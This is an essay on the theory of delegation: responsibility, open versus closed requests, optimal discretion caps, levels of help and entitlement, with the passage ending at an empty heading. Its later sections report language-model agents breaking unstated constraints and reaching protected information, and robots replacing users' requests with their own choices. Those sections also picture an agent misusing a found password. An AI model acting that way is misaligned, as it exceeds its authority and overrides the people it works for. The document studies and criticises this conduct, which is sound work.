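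Blame is harder to assign in groups, and Norman and Reed complain that Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory does not cover delegation to groups. Suppose the committee had told the two organisers, who each stayed at home expecting the other to meet the speaker, that one of them must go. Under the simplest formula, either one organiser is responsible or the other is, so if neither goes, there is no ground for blaming either in particular. Norman and Reed therefore make *each* organiser responsible for at least one of them going. Each must then find out what the other is doing, and both have failed if neither meets the speaker.

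### Down the chain

A delegate may delegate in turn. If the secretary asks a travel agent to book, the two go through all five steps of Norman and Reed's account as part of the secretary's own plan for satisfying the organiser. Once the agent books, all three are responsible for the booking. The agent has no direct obligation to the organiser. If the agent forgets, the agent has broken a commitment to the secretary, and the secretary has broken one to the organiser.

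Sometimes A chose B for B's own skill and doesn't want B to delegate the task further. Norman and Reed can't handle this by forbidding the act of delegating, because people delegate in so many ways that there is no single act to forbid. Nor can A demand that nobody else be responsible for the booking, since somebody else may already be. Instead, A requests that B be responsible for the booking and that B not be responsible for anyone else's responsibility for it. A can also require B to delegate, as when a customer tells a builder to find someone who can plaster properly.

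Long chains of delegation make it harder to find out who is responsible. Conte and Paolucci contrast dividing a task among equals in an organisation, which dilutes responsibility, with passing the task down through several levels, which hides responsibility. They propose simulations to find out which arrangement is preferable for different kinds of task, but report none.

A chain can also mix the two kinds of delegation. Suppose the secretary accepts the organiser's request, then leaves the booking to the speaker's husband, who has always done it when nobody else did. She has made him responsible for nothing, so the guard doesn't rule this out, although she has hardly satisfied the request wholeheartedly. If he forgets, the organiser can blame only the secretary. But the organiser's Monday evening depended on the husband remembering, and only the broad notion of delegation counts him as a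 link in the chain.

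## How much of the task should the delegator specify?

An organiser who leaves the speaker's travel to the secretary still has to decide how much to specify. "Book this flight" specifies almost everything. "Get the speaker here by Monday evening for under 600 euros" specifies a result, a deadline and a price limit, and the secretary works out the rest.

### Closed and open delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi call a delegation closed when the delegator believes it is handing over a completely specified task and expects the delegate only to execute it. In open delegation, the delegator either hands over just a result, leaving the action α in the task pair (α, g) blank, or describes α so loosely that there are many ways to do it.

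A request can also leave open when to act. "Put her on the train if that becomes necessary" names the action but lets the secretary judge whether and when to take it. "Put her on the train if the airline announces a strike" gives the secretary a condition to check but no extra freedom, because the organiser has specified the condition. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that some conditions take work to check. If the condition is that the flight will probably be two hours late, the secretary has to find and weigh forecasts, so the request is still open.

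Most requests fall somewhere between the extremes:

| Request | What the organiser settles | What the secretary decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Book her on the 14:10 on Monday" | The flight | Nothing beyond how to make the booking |
| "Book her a direct flight on Monday" | Means of transport and day | Airline, time and fare |
| "Get her here by Monday evening for under 600 euros" | Result, deadline and price limit | Means, route, day, and fare up to the limit |
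| "Put her on the train if that becomes necessary" | The fallback | Whether and when to use it |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, uses two scales where Falcone and Castelfranchi use one. Granularity is how coarse the objective is, and autonomy is how much freedom the delegator gives the delegate in pursuing it. A coarse objective can come with limited autonomy, as when an organiser asks the secretary to arrange travel for all twenty speakers, but only in economy class and only through the university's travel agent.

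No request to an autonomous agent is completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions as it goes. A secretary who has orders to book the 14:10 still has to do something when the airline's website rejects the card. The two parties may also read the same request differently. Suppose the organiser mentions the 14:10 as an example of a suitable flight, and the secretary takes it as an order and reports that the flight is full, although the 15:30 had seats. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect misunderstandings and conflicts from such mismatches. (A secretary who knows that the order is strict and books the 15:30 anyway has changed the task, which is a different problem.)

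### Why delegators leave tasks open

Some delegators leave a task open to save effort, and others because they don't know how to do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that even an expert has a reason to leave a task open, because the delegator often doesn't know what the world will be like when the delegate acts. For example, an organiser who used to be a travel agent can't know on Thursday which seats will be on sale on Friday, or whether the speaker's Monday meeting will overrun, but the secretary can find out at the time.

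To cover every eventuality with a closed request, the organiser has to think of every fact that matters beforehand. If there are five such facts and each can turn out in two ways, the instructions need up to 32 branches. "Get her here by Monday evening for under 600 euros" covers all 32 cases and any others the organiser didn't think of.

In return, the organiser gives up some decisions as well as the booking itself. A delegator who leaves an action open also delegates what Falcone and Castelfranchi call meta-actions, such as searching for a plan, applying it and sometimes choosing between alternatives. The decisions left to the delegate are its discretion. If the secretary has to choose between a €180 flight at six in the morning and a €420 flight at noon, the secretary decides whether letting the speaker sleep longer is worth €240 of the organiser's money, and the organiser may never learn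 that there was a choice.

Delegation is also usually partial. The delegate gets one piece of a larger plan and may know nothing about the others. When the delegation is also open, nobody knows the whole plan. The organiser doesn't know which flight the secretary chose, and the secretary doesn't know that the organiser intends to meet the speaker at the railway station. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that each part is still known to at least one agent, and they regard open delegation as one source of flexibility in such plans.

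This flexibility can cause problems where the task meets the rest of the plan. If the secretary books a flight, the speaker lands at the airport while the organiser waits at the station, even though the secretary and the organiser have both done what they undertook to do. An organiser who leaves the means of travel open therefore needs to say more about the rest of the plan than one who names a train. For example, saying "I'll be meeting her at the station at seven" helps the secretary choose without adding to the task.

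### Kinds of autonomy, and what the delegator must believe

Falcone and Castelfranchi separate two meanings of autonomy. One is self-sufficiency: a secretary with a company credit card depends less on the organiser for this task than one who has to ask for money. The other concerns what the delegate may decide, and here they distinguish three levels:

- Executive autonomy: the delegate decides nothing except how to carry out a plan that the delegator has fully specified.
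- Planning autonomy: the delegate chooses its own plan for reaching the delegated goal.
- Goal autonomy: the delegate may have or find goals of its own.

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished only executive from motivational autonomy. The 1999 scheme adds the middle level, where most open delegation belongs. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the delegate's own goals aside in the 1999 paper, so they measure the delegate's autonomy by how open the task is, how many decisions come with it, and how much of the checking the delegator gives up or leaves to the delegate.

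An agent's autonomy in this sense is always from somebody and with respect to something. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add in *Founding Autonomy* that joining an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also give it powers and resources that increase it. A secretary who must book through the university's agent has fewer flights to choose from, but can also hold seats without paying.

Open delegation requires the delegator to believe more about the delegate than closed delegation does. For a closed request, the organiser needs to believe that the secretary can and will make a booking. For an open one, the organiser must also trust the secretary to find or build a plan, choose sensibly among several, settle on one and persist with it, judge what resources it needs, and check its progress. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a delegator can hold some of these beliefs without the others,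 and that the beliefs it holds determine what it delegates. An organiser who thinks the secretary is good at finding connections but careless about money can ask for three options with prices and then choose one.

A delegator with little trust should close the request only if it knows enough to write a good one. By closing the request, the delegator relies less on the other agent's judgement and more on its own forecast. Suppose the organiser is 98 per cent sure that the secretary can and will book a named flight, but only 70 per cent sure that the flight will still have seats and suit the speaker. By the product formula for trust, which assumes independence, the closed request has a 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.69 chance of success. If the organiser also puts the secretary's planning at 0.95 and choosing at 0.9, and is 97 per cent sure that *some* suitable connection exists, the open request has a 0.98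 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.81 chance. Strict trust is lower for the open request (0.84 against 0.98), but broad trust is higher.

### Who really decides

Economists have studied the same choice since the 1970s, but they usually assume that the delegate is competent and well informed. Their concern is that the delegate's goals differ slightly from the delegator's.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. In their model, a delegator and a delegate must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Some projects would be so bad that someone who has learned nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Each party can spend effort on finding out. Write P for the probability that the delegator learns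 what the projects are worth and Q for the probability that the delegate does. The delegator's favourite project is worth 1 to the delegator, and the delegate's favourite is worth c on average, where c is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of finding out, the delegator can expect:

- if it keeps the right to decide: P + (1 − P) × Q × c
- if it hands the right over: Q × c + (1 − Q) × P

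In the first line, a delegator that has learned the facts chooses its own favourite. One that hasn't learned them approves whatever the delegate proposes, because c is better than nothing. The delegate then has real authority without any formal authority. For example, if an organiser insists on approving each booking but never looks at the alternatives, the secretary decides, even though the request ("book the one I approve") sounds closed.

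A delegator that hands over the right to decide loses control, but the delegate tries harder, since research is worth more to a delegate whom nobody can overrule. Suppose that learning the facts with probability P reduces the delegator's gain by P², and learning them with probability Q reduces the delegate's by Q². Suppose also that the delegate gets 1 from its own favourite and half of that from the delegator's. With c = 0.8, the delegate learns the facts 31 per cent of the time if the delegator keeps the right to decide and 43 per cent if it hands it over, and the delegator's net gain rises from 0.39 to 0.42. With c = 0.5, the delegate again works harder, but the delegator's net gain falls from 0.33 to 0.30. In this example, delegation benefits the delegator only if their interests agree well enough, and a delegator that already knows the subject has less to gain from it.

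Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between the two, contingent delegation. The delegate can start without approval, and the delegator can stop the project later at some cost, so it steps in only when the loss would be large. They also find that when interests diverge a lot, a subordinate has reason to withhold information that would help the superior investigate. This is a problem for a delegator who wants to write closed requests, because it may need the delegate's information to write them.

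### How much discretion is best?

In the model above, one party or the other has the right to decide. A delegator can also let the delegate choose within a limit, as the organiser does with "under 600 euros". In 1977, Bengt Holmström posed the problem of how to set that limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a version in which the delegator commits to a set of permitted decisions and the better-informed delegate picks the one it likes best. The delegator cannot make payments that depend on the choice.

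Suppose the right amount to spend on the speaker's travel is equally likely to be anywhere between €200 and €700, depending on things only the secretary can see, such as which seats are left and how tiring the cheap connection is. Let θ be this amount, rescaled so that €200 is 0 and €700 is 1. If the secretary spends y on the same scale, the organiser's loss is (y − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The secretary wants the speaker to be comfortable and prefers to spend more, θ + b, where b > 0.

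With full discretion, the secretary always overspends by b, so the loss is b². The organiser's best fixed order is the midpoint, 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever b is.

With a cap k, the secretary spends θ + b as long as this is below k, and k otherwise. The cap therefore changes the outcome only when θ is above k − b. A slight change in the cap changes the decision in exactly those cases, so the best cap is the amount the organiser would choose knowing only that θ is in that range. This is the average of θ there:

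k = (1 + k − b) / 2, which gives k = 1 − b

Below θ = 1 − 2b the secretary overspends by b. Above it, the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little, and its average square is b²/3. The expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

| Secretary's bias | Full discretion | Discretion up to the best cap | Best fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 (€50) | 0.010 | 0.0087, capped at 0.9 (€650) | 0.083 |
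| b = 0.2 (€100) | 0.040 | 0.029, capped at 0.8 (€600) | 0.083 |
| b = 0.4 (€200) | 0.160 | 0.075, capped at 0.6 (€500) | 0.083 |

"Under 600 euros" is the ideal request for a secretary who would like to spend €100 too much. When the bias is small, the cap hardly matters and a fixed order is about eight times worse than full discretion. When b is 0.4, full discretion is nearly twice as bad as a fixed order, and the best cap is only about 10 per cent better than the order, because the secretary uses its own judgement only when the right amount is in the lowest fifth of the range. At b = 0.5 the best cap is 0.5, which is no better than giving the order. As the delegate's preferences move away from the delegator's, the best request gradually leaves it less discretion.

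According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmström proved that in this setting no other set of permitted decisions beats a range with a cap. Alonso and Matouschek show that a range remains best in a wider class of cases if the two parties' preferences are aligned enough. But if the bias changes strongly enough with the circumstances, the delegator should offer just two options, according to a result by Melumad and Shibano that Ball and Gao cite.

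The calculation leaves out much of what makes real delegation hard. It assumes that the delegator knows b exactly. If an organiser sets the cap at 0.9 for a bias of 0.1, but the bias is really 0.4, the expected loss is 0.102, which is worse than giving a fixed order. The opposite mistake, a cap of 0.6 for a bias of 0.1, gives an expected loss of 0.027, so in this example it is safer to be too strict. The calculation also assumes that the delegate is perfectly competent, but a cap that limits a self-interested delegate offers little protection against a muddled one. Finally, it assumes that the delegator can describe every option in advance as a point on a line, can tell whether the delegate has exceeded the cap, and never goes back on the permission it gave, and that nobody checks the delegate's work.

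The model also assumes that the delegate knows θ without having to look. Ball and Gao instead assume that the secretary learns the right amount only by making an effort. A secretary with a bias of €100 who hasn't looked would spend €550, the average right amount plus €100. If the bias is small enough, the organiser should cap the spending and also forbid amounts close to €550. The secretary can then no longer fall back on that guess and has more reason to look. Sometimes the ban rules out an amount that, in hindsight, both of them would have preferred. Ball and Gao find that when the effort required falls within a certain range, the delegator even prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one. If the two agreed completely, the guess that the delegator has to forbid would also be its own best guess, so forbidding it would hurt the delegator more.

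### Specifying work for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work on a task, often over many steps, for example by running commands or editing files. Researchers can delegate the same task to an agent hundreds of times and change only the request, which they could not do with a human delegate.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a full request for each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or summarising access logs. They then wrote six weaker versions of each request by making the goal, the context (which files and sources to use) or the constraints (which actions and data are off limits) either ambiguous or missing. They tested every version on five models, each in four harnesses (the surrounding programs that give the model information and carry out its tool calls), with three runs per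 combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the full request.

| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
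| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. Agents that weren't given the goal mostly failed to finish. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as those given full instructions, but they broke the rules nearly every time. The delegator would see a finished job either way. The figure of zero is partly a result of the scoring, which counts rules that nobody told the agent, and of the tasks, which included tools that led to protected information. Still, an organiser who forgets to mention the budget is in a similar position, and so is the secretary.

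The context rows count against a simple argument for openness, which is that finding out local facts is the delegate's job. These agents used over 50 per cent more tokens looking for their sources and succeeded much less often, though the five-minute limit on each run may explain some of this. Nobody answered their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as not finishing. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assigning each run that asked a question the average result of the same system with the full request. On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, but success with missing constraints rises only from 0 to 3.2 per cent, largely because agents seldom asked about them. So a delegator can more safely leave out something that the delegate will notice is missing.

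More detail is not always worth the trouble, though. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five software repairs, with twelve versions of each request at three levels of reasoning effort. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user needs raised the average cost by 29.7 per cent. It had no credible effect on how often the agent fixed the fault, but the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98 per cent of the time, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Removing any one of five sections, such as the assumptions or the list of edge cases, lowered the cost by only a few per cent. The concrete test cases mattered most of any single section. Removing them made the agent take 7 per cent more steps, but this effect nearly vanished when the model reasoned at full effort.

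Smékal also tried a request that stated the solution and asked the agent only to apply it, which is about as closed as delegation gets. It cost between 5 and 19 per cent as much as the full specification, as one would expect when somebody had already found the fault. That comparison counts only the delegate's work and leaves out the work of finding the fault.

Telling an agent how to work, however, can make it use many more tokens. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests on six open models in which an instruction to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. The agents succeeded in 95.2 per cent of runs with the instruction and 96.5 per cent without it. A request that set the scope, asked for the smallest sufficient change and said when to stop did not measurably increase token use. Few of the tasks involved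 real design choices, where comparing approaches might have helped.

Writing a specification also affects the delegator. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people with training in software requirements write a short program with ChatGPT-4o, a much older model than those above. One third prompted as they liked. Another third first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest also had to write down what must always hold, what the program must never do, how it should treat unusual cases and how to break ties. Compared with free prompting, the simple template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7 per cent and the detailed one by 47.2 per cent. The hidden tests covered much the same categories as the detailed template, which probably favoured that group. People who had not written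 out such obligations overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those who had written them out judged their programs more cautiously.

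## How far may a delegate depart from the request?

An organiser may ask on Thursday for a seat on Monday's 14:10 flight, and on Friday the airline's pilots may call a strike. More detail in the request would not have helped. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several problems that can arise when one agent, A, makes a request of another, B: B may be unable to carry it out, it may be useless or self-defeating, it may endanger another of A's goals, or there may be a better way. B is closer to the facts and often notices the problem first, and then has to choose between doing what A asked and doing what A would presumably want.

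An open request also leaves B choices, but only ones A never made, whereas here B is thinking of changing a choice A has made. The same booking can therefore follow one request and depart from another. If the organiser asked only for the speaker to be in town by Monday evening, a secretary who books a train has used her discretion. If the organiser asked for the 14:10 and she books that train instead, she has replaced the organiser's plan with her own.

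### Seven levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify help by comparing the task A delegated with the task B takes on. Their 1999 paper defines five levels and mentions "sub-help" without defining it. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2023) defines all seven levels. Six of them are the combinations of whether B keeps the plan A asked for and whether B delivers less than the result A asked for, exactly that result, or more.

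Suppose the organiser has asked the secretary to book the 14:10 so that the speaker is in town by Monday evening.

| | Part of the result | The whole result | The result and more |
|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps A's plan | Sub-help: reserves a seat on the 14:10 but does not pay for it | Literal help: books the 14:10 | Overhelp: books the 14:10 and a hotel room |
| B changes A's plan | Critical sub-help: books a train to the nearest big city and leaves the last 80 km unsolved | Critical help: books a train for Monday because of the strike | Critical overhelp: books the train and a hotel room |

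Hypercritical help does not fit in the table. B takes up a goal or interest of A's that A had not considered, and so neither carries out the plan nor fully delivers the result. If the secretary learns that the journey would harm the speaker's health, she might arrange a video link instead. The audience would hear the talk, but the organiser asked for the speaker to be in town on Monday evening, and that would not happen.

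Overhelp, in which the delegate does more than was asked, has to extend a plan the delegator actually has. *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) describes the delegated plan as staying intact inside a larger one. Booking a hotel room counts as overhelp if the speaker is staying for Tuesday's sessions, but booking theatre tickets probably doesn't, even if the secretary means well.

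Critical help must preserve the "relevant" results of the plan, and only A's goals determine which results those are. Suppose the train costs €90 more than the 14:10 flight, and the ticket doesn't show why the organiser chose that flight. If the organiser chose it because it was quick, the train is critical help. If the organiser chose it because the travel budget was nearly gone, the price was one of the relevant results, and the secretary has delivered only part of what the organiser wanted.

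The secretary's video link may not be hypercritical help to the organiser, because she works for the speaker. If she arranges it purely for the speaker's sake and would have done so whatever the organiser wanted, she has adopted the speaker's goal and set the organiser's aside. The link then helps the organiser only if the organiser also has an interest in not making a guest ill. Most organisers do, but a delegate with loyalties to two people can easily mistake one person's interest for the other's.

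### What the delegate must know

For literal help, B needs to understand the request and be able to carry it out. Each of the other levels requires B to know something about A that the request may not contain.

To overhelp, the secretary must know the neighbouring parts of the organiser's plan, namely that the speaker is staying overnight and that nobody else is booking her a room. To give critical help, she must know what the flight was for. An organiser who wants the speaker there on Monday will welcome a train, but one who chose the airline to use up a voucher may not. The secretary must also be right about the facts, because changing the booking is pointless if the pilots call off their strike on Sunday. Critical overhelp requires all of this. To give hypercritical help, she must know what the organiser would care about if they had thought of it, and how they would weigh it against the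 talk.

The more judgements a delegate makes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose the secretary is 95 per cent sure that the strike will go ahead and 90 per cent sure that only the arrival time matters to the organiser. If these judgements are independent, the probability that the train is the right choice is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If she is also 85 per cent sure that the speaker has no room yet, the probability that the train and the hotel are both right is about 0.73. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to produce something that A did not expect.

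A sensible delegate therefore also needs to estimate how well it reads other people. In *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) built this into a robot's control program. The robot learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive a user and model the user's goals. They tested it in a simulation in which that ability gradually got worse, aiming to show that a robot that can estimate its own limits can still keep its user satisfied. The idea seems right, since a secretary who has twice misjudged an organiser should go back to booking exactly what the organiser asks for. Falcone and Castelfranchi likewise count low confidence in itself among an agent's reasons for narrowing its own autonomy. The simulation, however, can only show that the mechanism works under its designers' assumptions about users.

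### Conflicts between people who want the same thing

Whenever B goes beyond literal help, A and B at least appear to be in conflict, because A wants B to do one thing and B intends to do another. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the conflict collaborative when it comes from B's wish to help. They set aside misunderstandings and cases in which B has goals of its own. They argue that most collaborative conflicts disappear at once, because B means well and A usually expects some initiative and has entitled B to show it. When A does object, they trace the objection to one of three sources.

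One risk of departing from the request is lost coordination. The organiser's plan has many parts, and B may change one without knowing how the others depend on it. The secretary is right about the strike and books an excellent train, but the organiser has already paid for a car to the airport and asked a colleague to wait there with a sign. Extra help can also be redundant, as when the secretary spends €140 on a hotel room while the organiser is holding a block of twenty. In both cases the secretary's judgement was good, but she did not know the organiser's other arrangements. Telling the organiser straight away would prevent most of these losses.

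In another kind of conflict, A and B disagree about results. A knows or believes that B's action will not achieve what B expects. For example, the organiser may have heard that the train drivers are joining the strike. A's belief may be false, in which case B's plan was better. A and B can settle such a conflict by comparing evidence, if they have time.

The last kind of conflict concerns role and status. The organiser may agree that the train is better and upsets nothing else, but still object that it was not for the secretary to decide. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that a delegate who does *less* than A asked can overstep in the same way. They say that such conflicts go beyond their analysis of plans, and they do not pursue them. This kind may be the hardest of the three to resolve, because the secretary cannot answer the objection by showing that her plan was good.

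### Where entitlement comes from

They do define entitlement, which such objections depend on. When A delegates a task to B, A entitles B to it if it is common knowledge between them that A is committed not to oppose B's pursuing it or be surprised by it. By this definition, a request to book the 14:10 entitles the secretary to book that train, but her entitlement to book a different one has to come from somewhere else.

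The organiser can explicitly permit the secretary to depart from the request by adding "or whatever gets her here". Permission can also be implicit, as when the secretary's job is to manage travel and both of them take it for granted that she deals with strikes. A precedent can have the same effect, for example if she swapped a flight for a train last year and the organiser thanked her. If the organiser had never noticed the swap, the secretary would have learned that she could get away with it, but it would not be common knowledge between them that she may make such changes.

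On this account, if A is already committed to accepting a train, A seems to have delegated "the 14:10, or something else if necessary", and a secretary who books the train has done exactly what A delegated. Much critical help would then be literal help with a request that A worded too narrowly. It seems best to accept this slightly puzzling consequence and to separate two departures that can look alike. B may depart from A's words while keeping to what both of them understood, or B may depart from the understanding itself, which is when objections about role and status arise.

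"Not to be astonished" is a fairly practical test if the secretary asks what would astonish this organiser, not organisers in general. Few people would be astonished if she booked a hotel room for a speaker who is staying overnight, but most would be if she arranged a video link in place of a speaker. A can also entitle a delegate only to what A has the right to permit. The organiser cannot entitle the secretary to charge the train to the speaker's employer, because that permission belongs to the employer.

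### Robots that replace what people ask for

In a 2022 pilot study, Cantucci and Falcone used a small humanoid robot called Nao to test how people react to critical help. The robot acted as an assistant in a virtual museum. Each of the 26 participants told it which artistic period they liked best, which periods did not interest them, and how much detail they wanted, and the robot then chose a tour. It offered the visitor's favourite period if the museum's curators rated that period as highly relevant. If not, it looked for a highly relevant period in the same broad category, such as modern art, then for one in a neighbouring category, and finally picked at random among the periods the visitor had not ruled out. Nobody told the visitors that the robot might replace their choice.

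Eleven people got the period they had asked for (literal help) and fifteen got a different one (critical help). On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with the recommendation averaged 3 after critical help, 1.36 points lower than after literal help. Cantucci and Falcone report that 73.3 per cent of those who received critical help judged it positively, but they count a 3 as positive. Seven of the fifteen gave a 4 or a 5, four gave a 3, and the average implies that the other four all gave a 1.

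Besides its small numbers, the comparison is weak because the robot's rules determined who got which kind of help. The fifteen were people whose favourite period the curators rated lower, and they may have differed from the other eleven in other ways. It is also debatable whose goals the robot served. Cantucci and Falcone assume that the curators want what is good for visitors, so that following their ratings protects an interest the visitor cannot see. That is plausible for a museum, but less so for a shop whose robot steers customers towards whatever the manager rates highly.

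*Redefining User Expectations* reports a better-designed experiment, in which 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome each took two virtual tours in random order. On the literal tour, the robot showed the most relevant works from the visitor's favourite period. On the critical tour, it could include important works from other periods and took account of how much crowding the visitor tolerated. The tours simulated crowds by partly obscuring paintings in busy rooms and playing background noise over the robot's commentary. After each tour, the visitors answered three questions.

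| Average answer | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice, given the tastes they had stated (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5, where positive numbers mean a pleasant surprise) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

Visitors liked the tour more when the robot gave critical rather than literal help, but they rated its choice of tour lower. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini had predicted that critical help would score higher on both. They suggest that people feel some unease about a robot that departs from a request, even when they enjoy the outcome. This fits the idea that A can object to B's role while approving of B's plan. But the wording of the question about the choice probably contributed, since it asked visitors to compare the choice with their stated tastes, which literal help follows by design.

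The gain in satisfaction with the tour also depended on the order. It was clear among visitors who had the critical tour first and absent among those who had it second, although the paper's discussion describes the finding as independent of order. One simple explanation is that people tire. If the critical tour raised satisfaction by about a third of a point and a second tour of any kind lowered it by about as much, the effects would add up in the first group and cancel in the second. The benefit would then be real but modest. There may be other explanations, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

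In this larger study, the kind of help was chosen at random, so the robot did not judge when to depart from a request. The study therefore measures how people respond to critical help, and leaves open whether a robot can judge when to give it. *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, by Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, describes the same 84 visitors, so it adds no independent evidence. Nothing else in a visitor's day depended on which paintings the robot showed, so a bad choice could waste only a few minutes. We can therefore learn little about lost coordination from the pilot or the larger study.

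### Asking first

A delegate who is unsure can often ask. Whether that is better than acting depends on what a mistake would cost and on what the question would cost. Let p be the probability that A would approve of the change B has in mind, G the gain from a change that A would approve of, L the loss from one that A would not, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. Compared with doing exactly what A asked, B can expect these gains for A:

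- if B makes the change without asking: p × G − (1 − p) × L
- if B asks and A decides: p × G − c

Asking is better than departing from the request without asking when c is less than (1 − p) × L, and better than following the request as written when c is less than p × G.

Suppose the secretary is 90 per cent sure that the organiser would want the train. If she is right, the change saves €1,500, and if she is wrong, it wastes €200. Booking without asking is worth 0.9 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 200, or €1,330 on average. Phoning first costs €5 of everyone's time and is worth 0.9 × 1,500 − 5, or €1,345, so she should ring, though the difference is small. But if she cannot reach the organiser until Sunday, and there is an even chance that the train will be full by then, waiting costs an average of €675 and she should book.

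She has more reason to ask about the video link. Suppose she is only 60 per cent sure that the organiser would agree, and that the change is worth €3,000 if she is right and costs €4,000 if she is wrong. Acting is then worth €200 on average, while asking is worth €1,800 less the cost of the question. Hypercritical help will often call for asking too, because B is guessing at priorities that A has never expressed. The exception is an emergency. *Redefining User Expectations* describes a hypothetical museum robot that suggests a quieter room to a visitor who asked for a crowded one, and that calls an ambulance if it detects an abnormal heart rate. A visitor may reasonably expect to be consulted about the room, but a delay in calling the ambulance could do far more harm than an unnecessary call.

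A may mind having someone else decide, even when B is right. The museum visitors marked down the robot's choice even though they preferred the tour. If A does mind, that counts against acting whether or not the change is a good one, so asking is worthwhile more often. B can also reduce L by buying a refundable ticket, or reduce c by choosing a seat that the railway will hold until Sunday.

The calculation assumes that A gives a good answer. An organiser who has not followed the news may insist on the flight, and the secretary would then have done better to book the train without asking. The calculation also treats each question separately, but a secretary who rings about every booking takes up more of the organiser's time than delegating saved.

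One experiment with robots offers some evidence that B should handle a disagreement by asking, rather than by acting and then justifying the action. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it, while the robot's explanations made no significant difference. Explanations may still help trust recover after a refusal. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust fell by a similar amount whether or not a robot explained why it was declining to help, but it recovered better over time when the robot did explain.

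### Helpful and unauthorised

Whether an action serves A and whether B had the authority to take it are separate questions. A secretary with a hotel budget may book a room that the speaker does not need, which is poor overhelp but within her authority. If the organiser has told her not to use the conference's credit card and she uses it to buy the speaker the last seat on the train, she has exceeded her authority, even if the organiser is delighted to see the speaker.

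The difference between being able to do something and being entitled to do it matters especially for software agents, because they can often access more than their users mean them to use. A booking agent that can read an organiser's email may find the password to the conference's bank account there. The agent could then make a payment from the account, but by Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition it would not be entitled to, because having the password does not make it common knowledge that the organiser accepts the payment.

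The language-model agents that Huang and colleagues tested almost always kept to the limits stated in a request but seldom asked about unstated ones. This looks more like treating silence as permission than like defiance. The behaviour does not fit any of the seven levels, which compare plans and results, because many of the agents delivered the result the delegator wanted by means the delegator would have ruled out.

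A careful human assistant who came across protected files would probably wonder whether they were part of the job. Even with the full request, 1.3 per cent of the agents' runs broke a stated limit. At that rate, a thousand similar jobs a day would lead to about thirteen violations, though ordinary jobs may prompt fewer violations than the tests did.

The remedies also differ. An agent whose overhelp goes wrong needs to know more about the delegator's plan, such as the block of hotel rooms or the car at the airport. Knowing more about the plan will not stop an agent that treats usefulness as permission, and may give it more reasons to overstep.

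An explicit prohibition also removes any implicit entitlement that B might claim from its role or from precedent. If the organiser has ruled out the conference card, the secretary cannot justify using it by saying that she has always dealt with strikes as she saw fit. She can ring the organiser, ask the railway to hold the seat, or pay with her own card and hope for a refund. If none of these works, she has to let the seat go and tell the organiser at once, while somebody with the authority can still buy another.

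## What does a delegator do when it controls a delegate?

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, control combines monitoring, which gets information about the delegate's work, with intervention, which changes what happens next. For example, if a seat is lost and the secretary doesn't know or forgets to report it, the organiser has to find out some other way and then be able to replace it.

In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi still defined control as monitoring alone, an action aimed at finding out whether another action has succeeded, or whether some state of the world has come about or still holds. The speaker's seat on Monday's flight may be safe on Thursday but useless on Friday if the pilots call a strike, so checking the ticket once is not enough.

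### Monitoring and intervention apart

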